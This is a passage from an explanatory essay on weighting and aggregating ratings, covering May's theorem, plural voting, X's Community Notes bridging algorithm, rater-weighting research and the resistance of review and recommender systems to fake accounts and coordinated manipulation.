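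4. If an option is tied or ahead and somebody changes their vote in its favor, it wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the numbers are equal, neutrality requires a tie, since switching every vote leaves the numbers the same. One more vote for an option then breaks the tie, and further votes in its favor can't reverse the result. So the option with more votes always wins.

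Unequal weights violate anonymity, the condition that the result shouldn't depend on who cast which vote. If Ana has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, she can send the group to the Sichuan restaurant even if both of them vote against it. If she and Carl swapped votes, the group would eat somewhere else. This seems unfair when the vote is about what people enjoy, because nobody's enjoyment should count three times as much as anyone else's.

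But suppose the question is whether a dish contains peanuts, and Ana cooked it. Anonymity is then a bad condition, because it requires the group to count her answer the same as everyone else's. The log-odds weights for yes-or-no questions violate anonymity because they give more weight to more reliable raters. They also violate neutrality when one answer is more likely beforehand.

Weights based on people's records still treat them alike in a weaker sense, because the result would stay the same if Ana and Carl swapped their records as well as their votes. By May's theorem, any rule for two options other than majority rule violates at least one of the four conditions. For questions of fact there can be good reasons to give up anonymity, so the theorem doesn't prove that equal votes are always right.

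### Plural voting

Elections mix both kinds of question. Voters have different interests, but they also disagree about facts, such as whether a tariff will raise wages. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people more than one vote. He wanted almost everyone to have at least one, but excluded people who couldn't read, paid no taxes or lived on poor relief. People could earn extra votes through their occupation, a university degree or an exam open to everybody. But Mill said educated voters must never have enough votes to pass laws in their own interest against everyone else.

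Mill argued that when people manage something jointly, the wiser person's opinion deserves more weight. He proposed extra votes for people who held certain jobs or passed an exam. The votes for jobs amount to reputation weights, and the exam serves as a set of check questions. In studies of expert panels, job titles are weak predictors of accuracy, so the exam is the better idea, though passing it wouldn't prove that someone judges policies well.

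In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them a right to more power. His reply to anyone who claims such a right is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people could object to any particular test of political wisdom.

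Defenders of unequal votes answer that majorities also have power over people who never agreed to it. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions, much as defendants have a right to a competent jury. Every democracy also denies children the vote for lack of competence. A defender of Estlund can reply that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that another adult is wiser, and that an age limit doesn't rank people for life, because children grow up.

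Estlund's second objection is that educated voters, who also differ from other people in class, race and other ways, may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. A defender of plural voting could adjust the weights until the educated voters match the whole population in class and race. Estlund replies that the harmful bias might go with a trait nobody has thought to measure. That is possible, but the same could be true of the people who turn out to vote under equal voting. The strength of the objection depends on who has the burden of proof, and Estlund puts it on those who want unequal power.

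A restaurant site that gives Ana's ratings more weight doesn't force Carl to eat anywhere, so the objection about power hardly applies. But a site that favors one kind of reviewer also favors the mistakes and tastes those reviewers share, so the objection about shared error does apply.

### When one score has to serve two groups

A score can help some people at the expense of others, even if everyone is free to ignore it. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Stars* with an experimental market on Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each participant received £2.50 and could spend £1.70 of it on one of two quizzes about celebrities and fictional characters. The quizzes paid £0.45 for each correct answer, up to ten. Participants who didn't want a quiz could count zeros instead and keep the £2.50. Those who took a quiz could rate it from 1 to 5 stars, and 97%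 did.

In some markets one quiz was easier for everybody. In a pretest, people earned £3.90 on average from the easy quiz and £2.40 from the hard one. In other markets, the better quiz depended on the participant's age:

| | Quiz for older people | Quiz for younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants of 50 and above | £4.00 | £2.38 |
| Participants of 18 to 30 | £2.46 | £3.89 |

With equal numbers from both age groups, the two quizzes pay about the same on average, £3.23 and £3.14. A pooled rating therefore doesn't help people choose between them, although everybody could earn about £1.50 more by choosing the right quiz. Reweighting the ratings can't solve this, because each quiz would still have a single score and the two groups need opposite advice.

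For each type of market, the researchers ran 14 sequences of 30 people. Participants entered one at a time and saw each quiz's average rating and number of ratings so far. When one quiz was easier for everyone, ratings raised earnings, mainly because more people picked the easy quiz. When the better quiz depended on age, ratings didn't change average earnings but did change who earned the money. Younger participants gained relative to older ones when the ratings favored the quiz for younger people, and lost relative to them when the ratings favored the other quiz.

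Which quiz came out ahead depended a lot on chance. If the first few participants are young and pick the quiz that suits them, they earn well and rate it highly. Of the people who bought a quiz, 70.5% chose the one with the higher average rating, so later participants tended to follow the early ones, whatever their age.

Bohren and colleagues also tried three alternatives. Showing separate ratings for each age group raised average earnings. So did replacing the ratings with a recommendation based on each person's age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five didn't help, because the outcome then depended on which quiz reached five ratings first rather than on early tastes.

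This is good evidence that a pooled average can fail even when everybody rates honestly. The researchers registered the main comparisons in advance, but later added the test of which age group gained. The gains on a real site would probably be smaller, because these participants knew little about the quizzes apart from the ratings. The researchers also knew which trait divided their participants, because they chose the questions to divide them and left out people aged 30 to 50.

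A restaurant site can use past ratings to estimate which users have similar tastes. Film sites do this with matrix factorization, which gives each user and film a position on one or more scales and predicts a high rating when the positions match. The sites can then recommend different films to different people.

### How Community Notes scores a note

X's Community Notes uses the same method for the opposite purpose. It shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. If X instead showed each user the notes that people like them approve of, each political side would see corrections only of the other side's posts. Meta's Community Notes also requires agreement among people who have disagreed in the past.

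X's program used a simple majority rule when it began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. X replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm on February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. The model for rater $i$ and note $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \mu + b_i + q_j + v_i s_j + e_{ij}$$

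Here $\mu$ is the general level of all ratings, $b_i$ is the rater's leniency, and $q_j$ is the note's helpfulness, which is what X wants to know. The last two terms are the rater's viewpoint $v_i$ multiplied by the note's slant $s_j$, and the noise. When the viewpoint and slant have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The algorithm estimates the viewpoints and slants from the pattern of ratings, along with everything else, without labels for who is on the left or the right.

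For example, suppose the general level is 0.4, nobody is lenient or harsh, and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Two notes each have 20 ratings:

| | First camp | Second camp | Rated helpful | Helpfulness $q_j$ | Slant $s_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A simple average gives both notes the same score. The model attributes note B's 18 helpful ratings mostly to the raters' viewpoint, so they add little to its helpfulness. X normally publishes a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5, so only note A qualifies.

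Note B's helpfulness comes from the midpoint between the two camps' averages, however many raters each camp has. Each of the two raters in the second camp therefore has nine times as much influence as each of the 18 in the first. A rater gets more weight on notes that few people from their own camp have rated, regardless of the rater's title or record.

### The penalty for having few ratings

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect on a note's score as about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If $k$ raters have rated a note, and $\bar{d}$ is the average of their ratings after subtracting the general level, leniency and viewpoint, then

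$$q_j = \bar{d}\,\frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

This is the same kind of prior that keeps a film with two 5-star ratings from topping a list. A note needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40 if its average is 0.8, 18 if its average is 0.6, and 36 if its average is 0.5.

The penalty also means that bridging can violate positive responsiveness. A note with 18 ratings and an average value of 0.6 has a score of 0.4004. If a lenient rater, whose ratings average 0.7, then rates it helpful, that adds a value of only 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The score falls to 0.397, and the note no longer qualifies. For a note with a helpfulness of 0.4, the model predicts a rating of 1.1 from this person, so even a 1, the highest possible rating, is slightly below the prediction. Laprevotte also points out that a helpful rating from someone whose viewpoint matches the note's slant can lower the score, because the model then attributes more of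 the note's support to politics.

### One political scale or several?

X's model places raters' viewpoints on a single scale. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X chose one scale to avoid fitting noise when the program had few contributors, and expected to add more scales as it grew. Raters who agree on most political issues but disagree about, say, vaccines get similar positions on it, so their agreement on a note about vaccines doesn't count as bridging.

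Goyal and colleagues defend the single scale by pointing to the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes. They also worry that extra scales would absorb noise, since a typical rater rates fewer than 1% of all notes. But when they added a second scale to X's model, its average squared error on ratings not used to fit it fell from 0.082 to 0.071, or about 13%. This suggests that one scale misses real disagreements, though better prediction doesn't prove that a note's score is better. There is now more data to estimate a second scale, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a two-scale model to 213 million ratings by about 1.07 million people.

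### Filtering raters by their record

X also excludes some raters altogether. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page from an older version of X's guide, describes two rounds of scoring. The first round uses everyone with enough ratings, and the second keeps only raters whose record is good enough. The record is

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of a rater's ratings that X can check, $s$ is how many of them matched the note's final status, and $h$ is the number of highly abusive notes that the person rated helpful. To count, a rater needs at least 10 ratings in total and a score of at least 0.66. Someone who matched the final status on 14 of 20 notes scores 0.70 and stays in. Rating one abusive note as helpful would lower that score to 0.20, and a person with an otherwise perfect record would need 30 checked ratings to make up for it.

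Only ratings made in the first 48 hours and before the note got a status count toward the record. Otherwise people could improve their scores by looking up old notes and agreeing with the outcome. X also excludes people who have written too many unhelpful notes, although they may still be good judges of other people's notes.

X has changed its scoring several times since, so the cut-offs may be different now. In the version described here, a rater's weight is either zero or the same as everybody else's. This is much like a select crowd, except that it drops the worst raters instead of keeping only the best. The check is circular, because a note's final status depends on the ratings of the people being checked.

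### Why predictable raters shouldn't get more weight

X's model gives the remaining raters equal weight after subtracting the effects of their leniency and viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues explain why weighting them by precision fails to improve on this.

Suppose Carl rates every note that helps his party as helpful and every note that hurts it as not helpful. The model can predict his ratings almost perfectly from his viewpoint, so his noise variance is only, say, 0.01. Ana pays attention to accuracy, but she is sometimes tired or rushed, and her noise variance is 0.09. Precision weights would give Carl nine times as much influence as Ana, even though his ratings contain no information about the notes' helpfulness once the model has subtracted his viewpoint.

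Precision weights are right only when all raters respond equally strongly to quality. Carl, an extreme case of a flat rater, doesn't respond to it at all. Someone who rates every note helpful is just as predictable and uninformative. People whose politics don't fit on one scale have the opposite problem, because the model predicts their ratings badly and precision weights would reduce their influence. In the data from X, the precision weights that Goyal and colleagues calculated rose sharply with the strength of a rater's political viewpoint.

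Their alternative adds a slope for each rater, the sensitivity $\rho_i$. If $d_{ij}$ is a rating after subtracting the general level, leniency and viewpoint, a note's score becomes

$$q_j = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\,d_{ij}}{\sum_i \rho_i^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty. If every sensitivity is 1, this is X's current formula. The algorithm estimates a rater's sensitivity from how closely their ratings follow the scores of all the notes they have rated, and pulls the estimate toward 1 when there is little data. Carl's sensitivity would move toward zero as he rated more notes.

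They tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes by 412,381 people, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Sensitivity seems to be a lasting trait. When they split each person's ratings into two random halves, the sensitivity estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. Strong partisans had only slightly lower sensitivities than other people, so the method doesn't simply penalize strong views.

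To test whether the weights help, the researchers used new notes that eventually got at least 200 ratings. They estimated each note's score from its first few ratings or from a random sample, and compared the result with the model's own estimate from later data. On the random samples, the new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than X's model to get equally close to its later estimate. For example, it needed about 15 ratings to do as well as X's model did with 20.

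The weights alone can't easily explain a saving of a quarter of the ratings. By the paper's formula, giving every rater equal weight raises the variance of a note's score by a fraction equal to the squared standard deviation of the sensitivities divided by their squared mean. The middle 80% of raters have weights between 0.79 and 1.21, which implies an increase of about 3%. The true differences may be larger than the estimates, since the method pulls the estimates toward 1, but they would have to be much larger to save that many ratings. Part of the saving may come from comparing each model with its own later estimates, which favors a stable model even if it is wrong. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

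The researchers therefore also generated ratings for notes whose true quality they had chosen. The new method's error was 6% lower than that of X's model when all raters were good, 26% lower when 30% of them ignored quality, and 37% lower when half of them did. This supports the method if many raters are really that bad, but the researchers generated the ratings from their own model, which gives the method an advantage.

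They also simulated attacks on the real data. In one test, they replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 of the 172,780 most active people with random ratings, purely partisan ratings or only helpful ratings. When an honest rater was paired at random with an attacker, the honest rater still had the higher sensitivity about 96% of the time. These attackers were easy to spot because they didn't all push the same notes in the same direction.

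In the harder test, 100 groups of raters with established records each gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other political side. The table shows the average squared change in the scores of the notes under attack, measured in standard deviations:

| Raters in each group | X's model | With sensitivities | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
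| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring makes the improvement look larger than it is. With 80 raters in each group, the typical shift falls by 17%, from about 0.57 to 0.48 standard deviations. So the weights reduce the damage from a coordinated group but don't prevent it. Goyal and colleagues point out that attackers could also rate honestly until they had a high sensitivity, then use it against a few notes.

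They answer the objection that unequal influence is unfair by saying that Community Notes combines information and isn't a vote. That is reasonable as long as people are judging whether a note is accurate and useful. A more serious worry is that the method rewards conformity. Suppose a doctor spots a mistake in a note that most people on both sides like. Goyal and colleagues expect the doctor's sensitivity to end up high, but only if later raters come to agree, and if they never do, the doctor loses influence for a correct rating.

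### How often does bridging fail?

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings because nobody knows the true helpfulness of the real notes on X. They gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and slant, then checked whether the algorithm published the right ones.

When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The researchers then simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with as few ratings per note as on the real site. The algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. That figure exceeded 80% when raters differed a lot in leniency. When the notes were very polarized, almost 80% of the published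 notes were unhelpful.

Data from X fit the finding that many helpful notes go unpublished. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 1.85 million notes written up to January 2025, X had rated 7.9% helpful and 4% not helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The finding that most published notes could be unhelpful has less support. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Accurate notes can still be biased or irrelevant, but 98% accuracy would be unlikely if 80% of published notes were bad.

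Truong and colleagues also added bad raters, who rated helpful notes as unhelpful but otherwise behaved normally. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. X's filter removed most of the bad raters while they were rare. Above 12%, they changed the final status of so many notes that their ratings looked accurate, and the filter stopped working. The same loop can make a rater with a large weight look reliable when the site compares raters with its own verdicts.

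Twelve percent of the 1.07 million X raters in *Two Fault Lines* is about 128,000 people, and they would all have to act against helpful notes of every political slant. Groups with a narrower aim are more realistic. Truong and colleagues found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could keep particular helpful notes from being published.

Such campaigns exist. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note, which corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had reached helpful status within about three hours and lost it about a day after the request. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since ordinary ratings can also make a note lose its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University,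 found at least twenty similar requests from that channel and one other.

Attackers can also try to get a bad note published. They need only enough fake votes on a site that uses simple majority, but bridging requires accounts that seem to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, used X's data to estimate how much effort this takes. Among notes with at least 10 ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could reach the publication threshold with fewer than 10 coordinated ratings.

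They studied only the core model, without X's other defenses, such as its detection of groups that always rate the same notes. They also assumed that nobody else would respond to the note once it was published, but in practice more people would then see it and could rate it as unhelpful. So 10.7% is more of an upper limit than a forecast. X has since added protections based on the study. Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, which also violates positive responsiveness.

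### Notes that nobody finishes rating

Many notes fail simply because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all of the core model's requirements except a helpfulness of 0.40. About a third of them, 178,783, would reach 0.40 if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. But among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings that counted after their first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

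Some of these notes were just lucky with their first few raters and don't deserve to be published. The penalty keeps them out and makes it harder for a small group to get a note published. But a penalty strong enough to do this also blocks good notes that people have stopped rating.

Laprevotte proposes comparing each note with notes that X has already published. The comparison uses four measures for each side of the political scale: the note's support, its opposition, its number of ratings, and its number of ratings from people with strong views. The rule publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong on all eight measures as that of a set number of published notes. It rejects the note if any note that X rated unhelpful has evidence at least as strong on all eight. The note also needs a minimum amount of support, and it must still pass if it receives an additional strongly negative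 rating.

Under this rule, an extra favorable rating can never cause X to withdraw a note, as long as the raters' estimated leniencies and viewpoints and the list of earlier notes stay fixed. The rule therefore avoids the failure of positive responsiveness in X's formula. It also avoids the penalty, because it adds up a note's support instead of averaging it.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 that X hadn't. For notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, which is a small gain if, as Truong and colleagues report, notes take 26 hours on average to appear. The larger benefit is the extra notes, which a sample of raters chosen to represent the population rated about as helpful as the notes that only X published.

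This comparison is encouraging, but it covers only the notes on which the two systems disagree, and the rule misses about a quarter of what X publishes. The rule also uses X's earlier decisions as its standard, so if X has published biased or manipulated notes, new notes with similar ratings will qualify too.

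## How do people game rating systems, and do weights help?

*Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) matches Yelp ratings with Washington State revenue data and estimates that one more star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. Yelp displays a rounded average, so two restaurants with almost identical averages can show different ratings. Comparing restaurants just above and below a rounding threshold separates the effect of the displayed rating from the effect of better food. Ratings affect revenue at independent restaurants but not at chains.

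Suppose a site rounds to the nearest half star, and a restaurant has 50 reviews averaging 3.2. Two fake 5-star reviews lift the average to 3.27 and the displayed rating from 3 to 3.5. If half a star has half the effect of a full star, that increase is worth 2.5 to 4.5% of revenue. Customers respond more strongly to a rating when the restaurant has many reviews and when "elite" reviewers wrote them, so a fake review from an elite account is worth more.

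### Honest raters can exaggerate too

Raters with nothing to sell may still want to pull a score toward their own opinion. *Aggregating Reputation Feedback* (Garcin, Faltings and Jurca, 2009) gives an example in which five ratings average 4 and a sixth rater thinks the score should be 3. Say the five ratings are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. If the sixth rater gives 3 stars, the average falls to 3.83, but if he gives 1 star, it falls to 3.5, which is closer to what he wants.

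Raters can exaggerate in opposite directions to pull the average toward the score they want. Suppose five diners want the score to be 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. If they give 1, 2, 2, 5 and 5 instead, the average is 3, and none of them can bring it closer to the score they want by changing their own rating. The ratings look polarized even though all five opinions are moderate. Garcin and colleagues suspect that such tactics cause much of the bias on review sites. They don't test this, and they also mention a simpler explanation, that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review.

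With the median, Carl gains nothing by exaggerating. The median of the six ratings is 4 whether he gives 3 stars or 1, because his rating is below the median either way. He could move the median only by rating above it, and that could only raise the score, but he wants it lower. Rules like this, under which no rater gains by misreporting their view, are called strategyproof.

The argument assumes that raters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has a favorite score and likes other scores less the further they are from it. But the favorite score may not be an honest judgment of quality, so a rival owner whose favorite score is 1 star will still give 1 star under the median.

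The median is one of a family of strategyproof rules for such preferences, although Garcin and colleagues write that it is the only one. The theorem they rely on, from Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), describes the rules that are strategyproof, anonymous and efficient. A rule is efficient if no other score would suit some raters better without suiting others worse. Every rule with all three properties adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, fewer than there are raters, and takes the median of them all. With five raters and four fixed ballots of 1 star, the result is the lowest rating. With two fixed ballots of 1 star and two of 5, the fixed ballots cancel out and the result is the ordinary median.

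Spreading the fixed ballots evenly gives a compromise between the median and the mean. For five raters on a five-star scale, the fixed ballots would be 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. If one person gives 1 star and four give 5, the result is 4.2, the same as the mean, while the ordinary median is 5. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) show in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that this is the only strategyproof rule that always matches the mean when every rater gives either the lowest or the highest score.

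### Fake hotel reviews under four kinds of average

Garcin and colleagues also tested how many fake ratings it takes to change a hotel's place in a ranking. They used reviews of up to 100 hotels in each of four cities, collected from a travel site in 2007, and added 5-star ratings to one hotel at a time until its rank changed. They also tried the mode, the most common rating, which was much harder to move than the mean. The table shows the average number of fake ratings needed for the others:

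| City | Weighted mean | Simple average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Las Vegas | 2.2 | 5.1 | 40.6 |
| New York | 2.2 | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Sydney | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The weights here depend on how recent a rating is, not on the rater's reputation. Discounting old reviews makes sense for a restaurant whose quality changes, but it also makes the score easier to manipulate, because a fake review gets the most weight when it arrives.

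The median's advantage comes partly from coarse scores. On a five-star scale, most hotels tie on the median, and Garcin and colleagues break ties by the number of reviews. A few new ratings can also make the median jump. If 51 people give a hotel 4 stars and 49 give it 5, three more 5-star ratings raise the median from 4 to 5, while the simple average rises by less than 0.02.

### Does a weighted median stay strategyproof?

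The weighted median is the rating at which no more than half of the total weight lies below it and no more than half above it. If Ana has 45% of the weight, Ben 30% and Carl 25%, and they give 4, 3 and 1 stars, the weighted median is 3. Ana can't raise it by giving 5 stars. With fixed weights, the rule works as if each rater cast the same rating several times, so it stays strategyproof. The weights can even come from an exam or a past record, as long as nothing the raters do now can change them. (A rater with more than half of the weight sets the score alone, which is strategyproof but defeats the purpose of asking the others.)

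Raters can gain by lying under a weighted median when the weights depend on what people report. Bielous and Meir (2023), in *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, study a system in which people who don't vote hand their vote to the nearest active voter. Suppose the active voters are two critics, Ana, who thinks a restaurant deserves 2 stars, and Ben, who thinks it deserves 4.5. A reader who would give 3 stars is closer to Ana, so Ana has two votes and the weighted median is 2. If Ben instead reports 3.9, the reader's vote goes to him and the score becomes 3.9, which is closer to his real opinion.

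It has also moved the score slightly closer to 3, the median of all three true opinions. Bielous and Meir show that repeated lying by the critics can lead to the best available outcome under mild restrictions, but can lead to a worse outcome than no delegation if the critics know little about the readers. Readers never gain by choosing a critic other than the nearest.

Weights based on past accuracy create a different problem, because a rating now affects the rater's influence later. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) considers forecasters who lose weight in proportion to the distance between their forecast and the outcome. For example, Ana thinks there is a 49% chance of rain. Her expected penalty is 0.4998 if she reports 49% and 0.49 if she reports 0%, so she reports 0%. Ben is certain of rain and reports 100%. Their forecasts average 50%, although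 their real beliefs average 74.5%.

Squaring the distance fixes this. Ana's expected penalty is then 0.25 if she says 49% and 0.49 if she says 0%, so she does best by answering honestly. Unsquared distance doesn't cause this problem when people forecast a number, such as a candidate's share of the vote, because they do best by stating the median of what they expect.

Squaring works if raters want to maximize their own expected weight. But they may instead want more influence than the other raters. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) points out that in that case the classic weighting algorithms give people an incentive to misreport. The paper's own algorithms remove that incentive for forecasters who think only one round ahead.

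Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first method that also works for forecasters who plan further ahead. For each past event, it picks one forecaster at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability between 50% and 75%, higher for worse forecasts. It then follows the forecaster with the fewest points. An honest forecast minimizes the chance of a point on every event, as long as forecasters regard the events as independent. The method's total error exceeds the best forecaster's, and the excess grows roughly with $\sqrt{TN}$ for $T$ events and $N$ forecasters, so the excess per event shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows.

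The lottery slows learning. Suppose one forecaster has an average squared penalty of 0.1, and another always says 50% and has a penalty of 0.25. The method follows the better forecaster only about 60% of the time after 100 events, and about 79% after 1,000.

### Many accounts

One person can rate the same thing many times by opening many accounts, which computer scientists call a sybil attack. Each fake account's rating has to stay within the scale, but the attacker can keep opening accounts. If a hotel has 100 ratings averaging 4.5, an attacker needs 17 one-star ratings to lower the average to 4. If new accounts have a tenth of the weight of established ones, the attacker needs 167.

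Low starting weights reduce the damage, but they also apply to genuine newcomers. Garcin and colleagues note that most users of typical review sites write only one review. If 70 of a hotel's 100 raters are newcomers with a weight of 0.1, the other 30 have a weight of 1, and all the raters are equally accurate, the weighted average is only as precise as a simple average of 45 ratings.

Weights can also make the attack worse if the accounts can earn weight by exchanging votes or trust, or just by agreeing with one another. Personalized recommendations have a similar problem. Many sites predict what someone will like by giving more weight to users with similar ratings, and *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that this method is highly susceptible to manipulation. An attacker who copies someone's past ratings gets a large weight in that person's recommendations.

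### Fresh accounts after a bad record

A rater with a bad record can open a new account and start again. If new accounts start with an average weight, anyone whose weight has fallen below average can quickly get back to average by doing this. A site that wants bad records to matter has to start newcomers at or near the lowest weight.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model trades between people paired at random, who can each be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When nobody can change their name, people can punish anyone who cheated in the last round by cheating them in turn, which gives everyone a reason to stay honest.

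If people can freely change names, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Honesty can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established members sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, the established members must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average gain per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group in which people occasionally make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has cheated would be fairer, but in a large group someone cheats by mistake in almost every round.

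The model is about trade, but a rating site also imposes a form of dues when it gives new raters low weight. Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would exclude poor honest people. The other is an intermediary that gives each person one name per site for life. The intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify the name without learning which person has it, but it still has to verify that each applicant is a different person.

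### A good record, built up and then spent

Reputation weights do the most harm when an attacker has a high weight. Suppose a restaurant has 20 ratings that average 4 stars, each with a weight of 1, and a long-standing account gives it 1 star. With equal weights, the average falls to 3.86. If the account has a weight of 10, the average falls to 3. An attacker can earn a high weight by rating restaurants that everyone agrees about, or buy an account that already has one.

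A site can cap any one rater's share of the total weight. With a cap of 10%, the average in the example falls only to 3.7. But a cap also keeps the site from making full use of an exceptional rater. In the earlier film example, capping Ana's weight at 50% instead of the ideal 76% raises the variance of the score from 0.19 to 0.26, which is higher than the variance of her rating alone.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) describes a kind of median with a built-in cap. If $\theta_n$ is the rating from rater $n$, measured from some neutral value, the score is the number $z$ that minimizes

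$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score toward the neutral value, so adding one rater can't move the score by more than $L$. With a neutral value of 3 stars and an $L$ of 0.05, five fake 5-star ratings of a new restaurant raise its score only to 3.25. Five genuine 5-star ratings would raise it no further. Forty fake accounts can still bring the score to 5, so a cap on each rater's influence also needs some limit on the number of accounts.

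### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose a way to make accounts earn their influence by being useful. It predicts what one person, say Dee, will like:

1. The site has a running prediction for each restaurant, such as a 50% chance that Dee will like it.
2. Ana rates the restaurant, and her rating would change the prediction to 90%.
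3. The site moves the prediction only as far as Ana's balance allows. The balance starts at a small number, $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage it will tolerate.
4. When Dee rates the restaurant, the site checks whether Ana's change made the prediction better or worse, and adds the improvement to her balance or subtracts the harm.

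The third step can move the prediction toward the rater's rating by a fraction of the distance equal to the rater's balance. If $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 100, Ana's balance starts at 0.01 and her rating moves the prediction from 50% to 50.4%. If Dee likes the restaurant, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.246, and Ana's balance rises to 0.014. If Dee doesn't, Ana's balance falls to 0.006. The balance can't become negative because the squared error can't rise by more than the balance.

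Each account can therefore do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, and $n$ accounts together at most $c$. In the example, a hundred fake accounts can add no more than 1 to the total squared error across all of Dee's predictions. For comparison, moving one prediction from 50% to 100% for a restaurant that Dee hates would add 0.75. An account gains little by repeating another account's rating, because the first account has already moved the prediction.

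The bound also covers accounts that build up a good record and then abuse it, since they must first do about as much good as they later do harm. But it limits net damage, not the damage to any one item. An owner could rate 20 other restaurants honestly, then use all the influence gained to lower a rival's rating. Dee's predictions would be no worse overall than without the owner's ratings, but the rival would still lose customers. Resnick and Sami argue that attackers have no incentive when damage is limited, but this owner would still benefit from hurting the rival. The bound also counts only the immediate change to a prediction, while an attacker may be able to distort later predictions too.

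This protection delays the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose each prediction starts at 50%, Ana's ratings always point to 90% or 10%, and nine out of ten are right. She needs to give roughly 20 ratings before her ratings count in full. Protecting against 1,000 fake accounts instead of 100 adds about nine more. In general, the information that the site discards from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of $n/c$.

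Resnick and Sami prove that no other method with the same protection can do fundamentally better. If 1,000 accounts rate by coin toss, about one of them will be right ten times in a row. A site can't tell that account from a good newcomer until it has seen more ratings, so it has to limit the influence of both. If an attacker could create unlimited fake accounts, the site would have to ignore all raters.

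*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a later protocol that helps users decide whom to deal with and limits the damage from each malicious user. The worst-case loss per honest user doesn't depend on the number of users, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for several groups with incompatible tastes. The damage can still grow with the number of malicious accounts, so a site needs some way to limit the number of accounts, such as Friedman and Resnick's one name per person.

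## How much should the public be told about the weights?

Sites that weight ratings usually say so, but few publish the weights. Secrecy can make a score harder to manipulate, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the weights are any good.

### What the sites disclose

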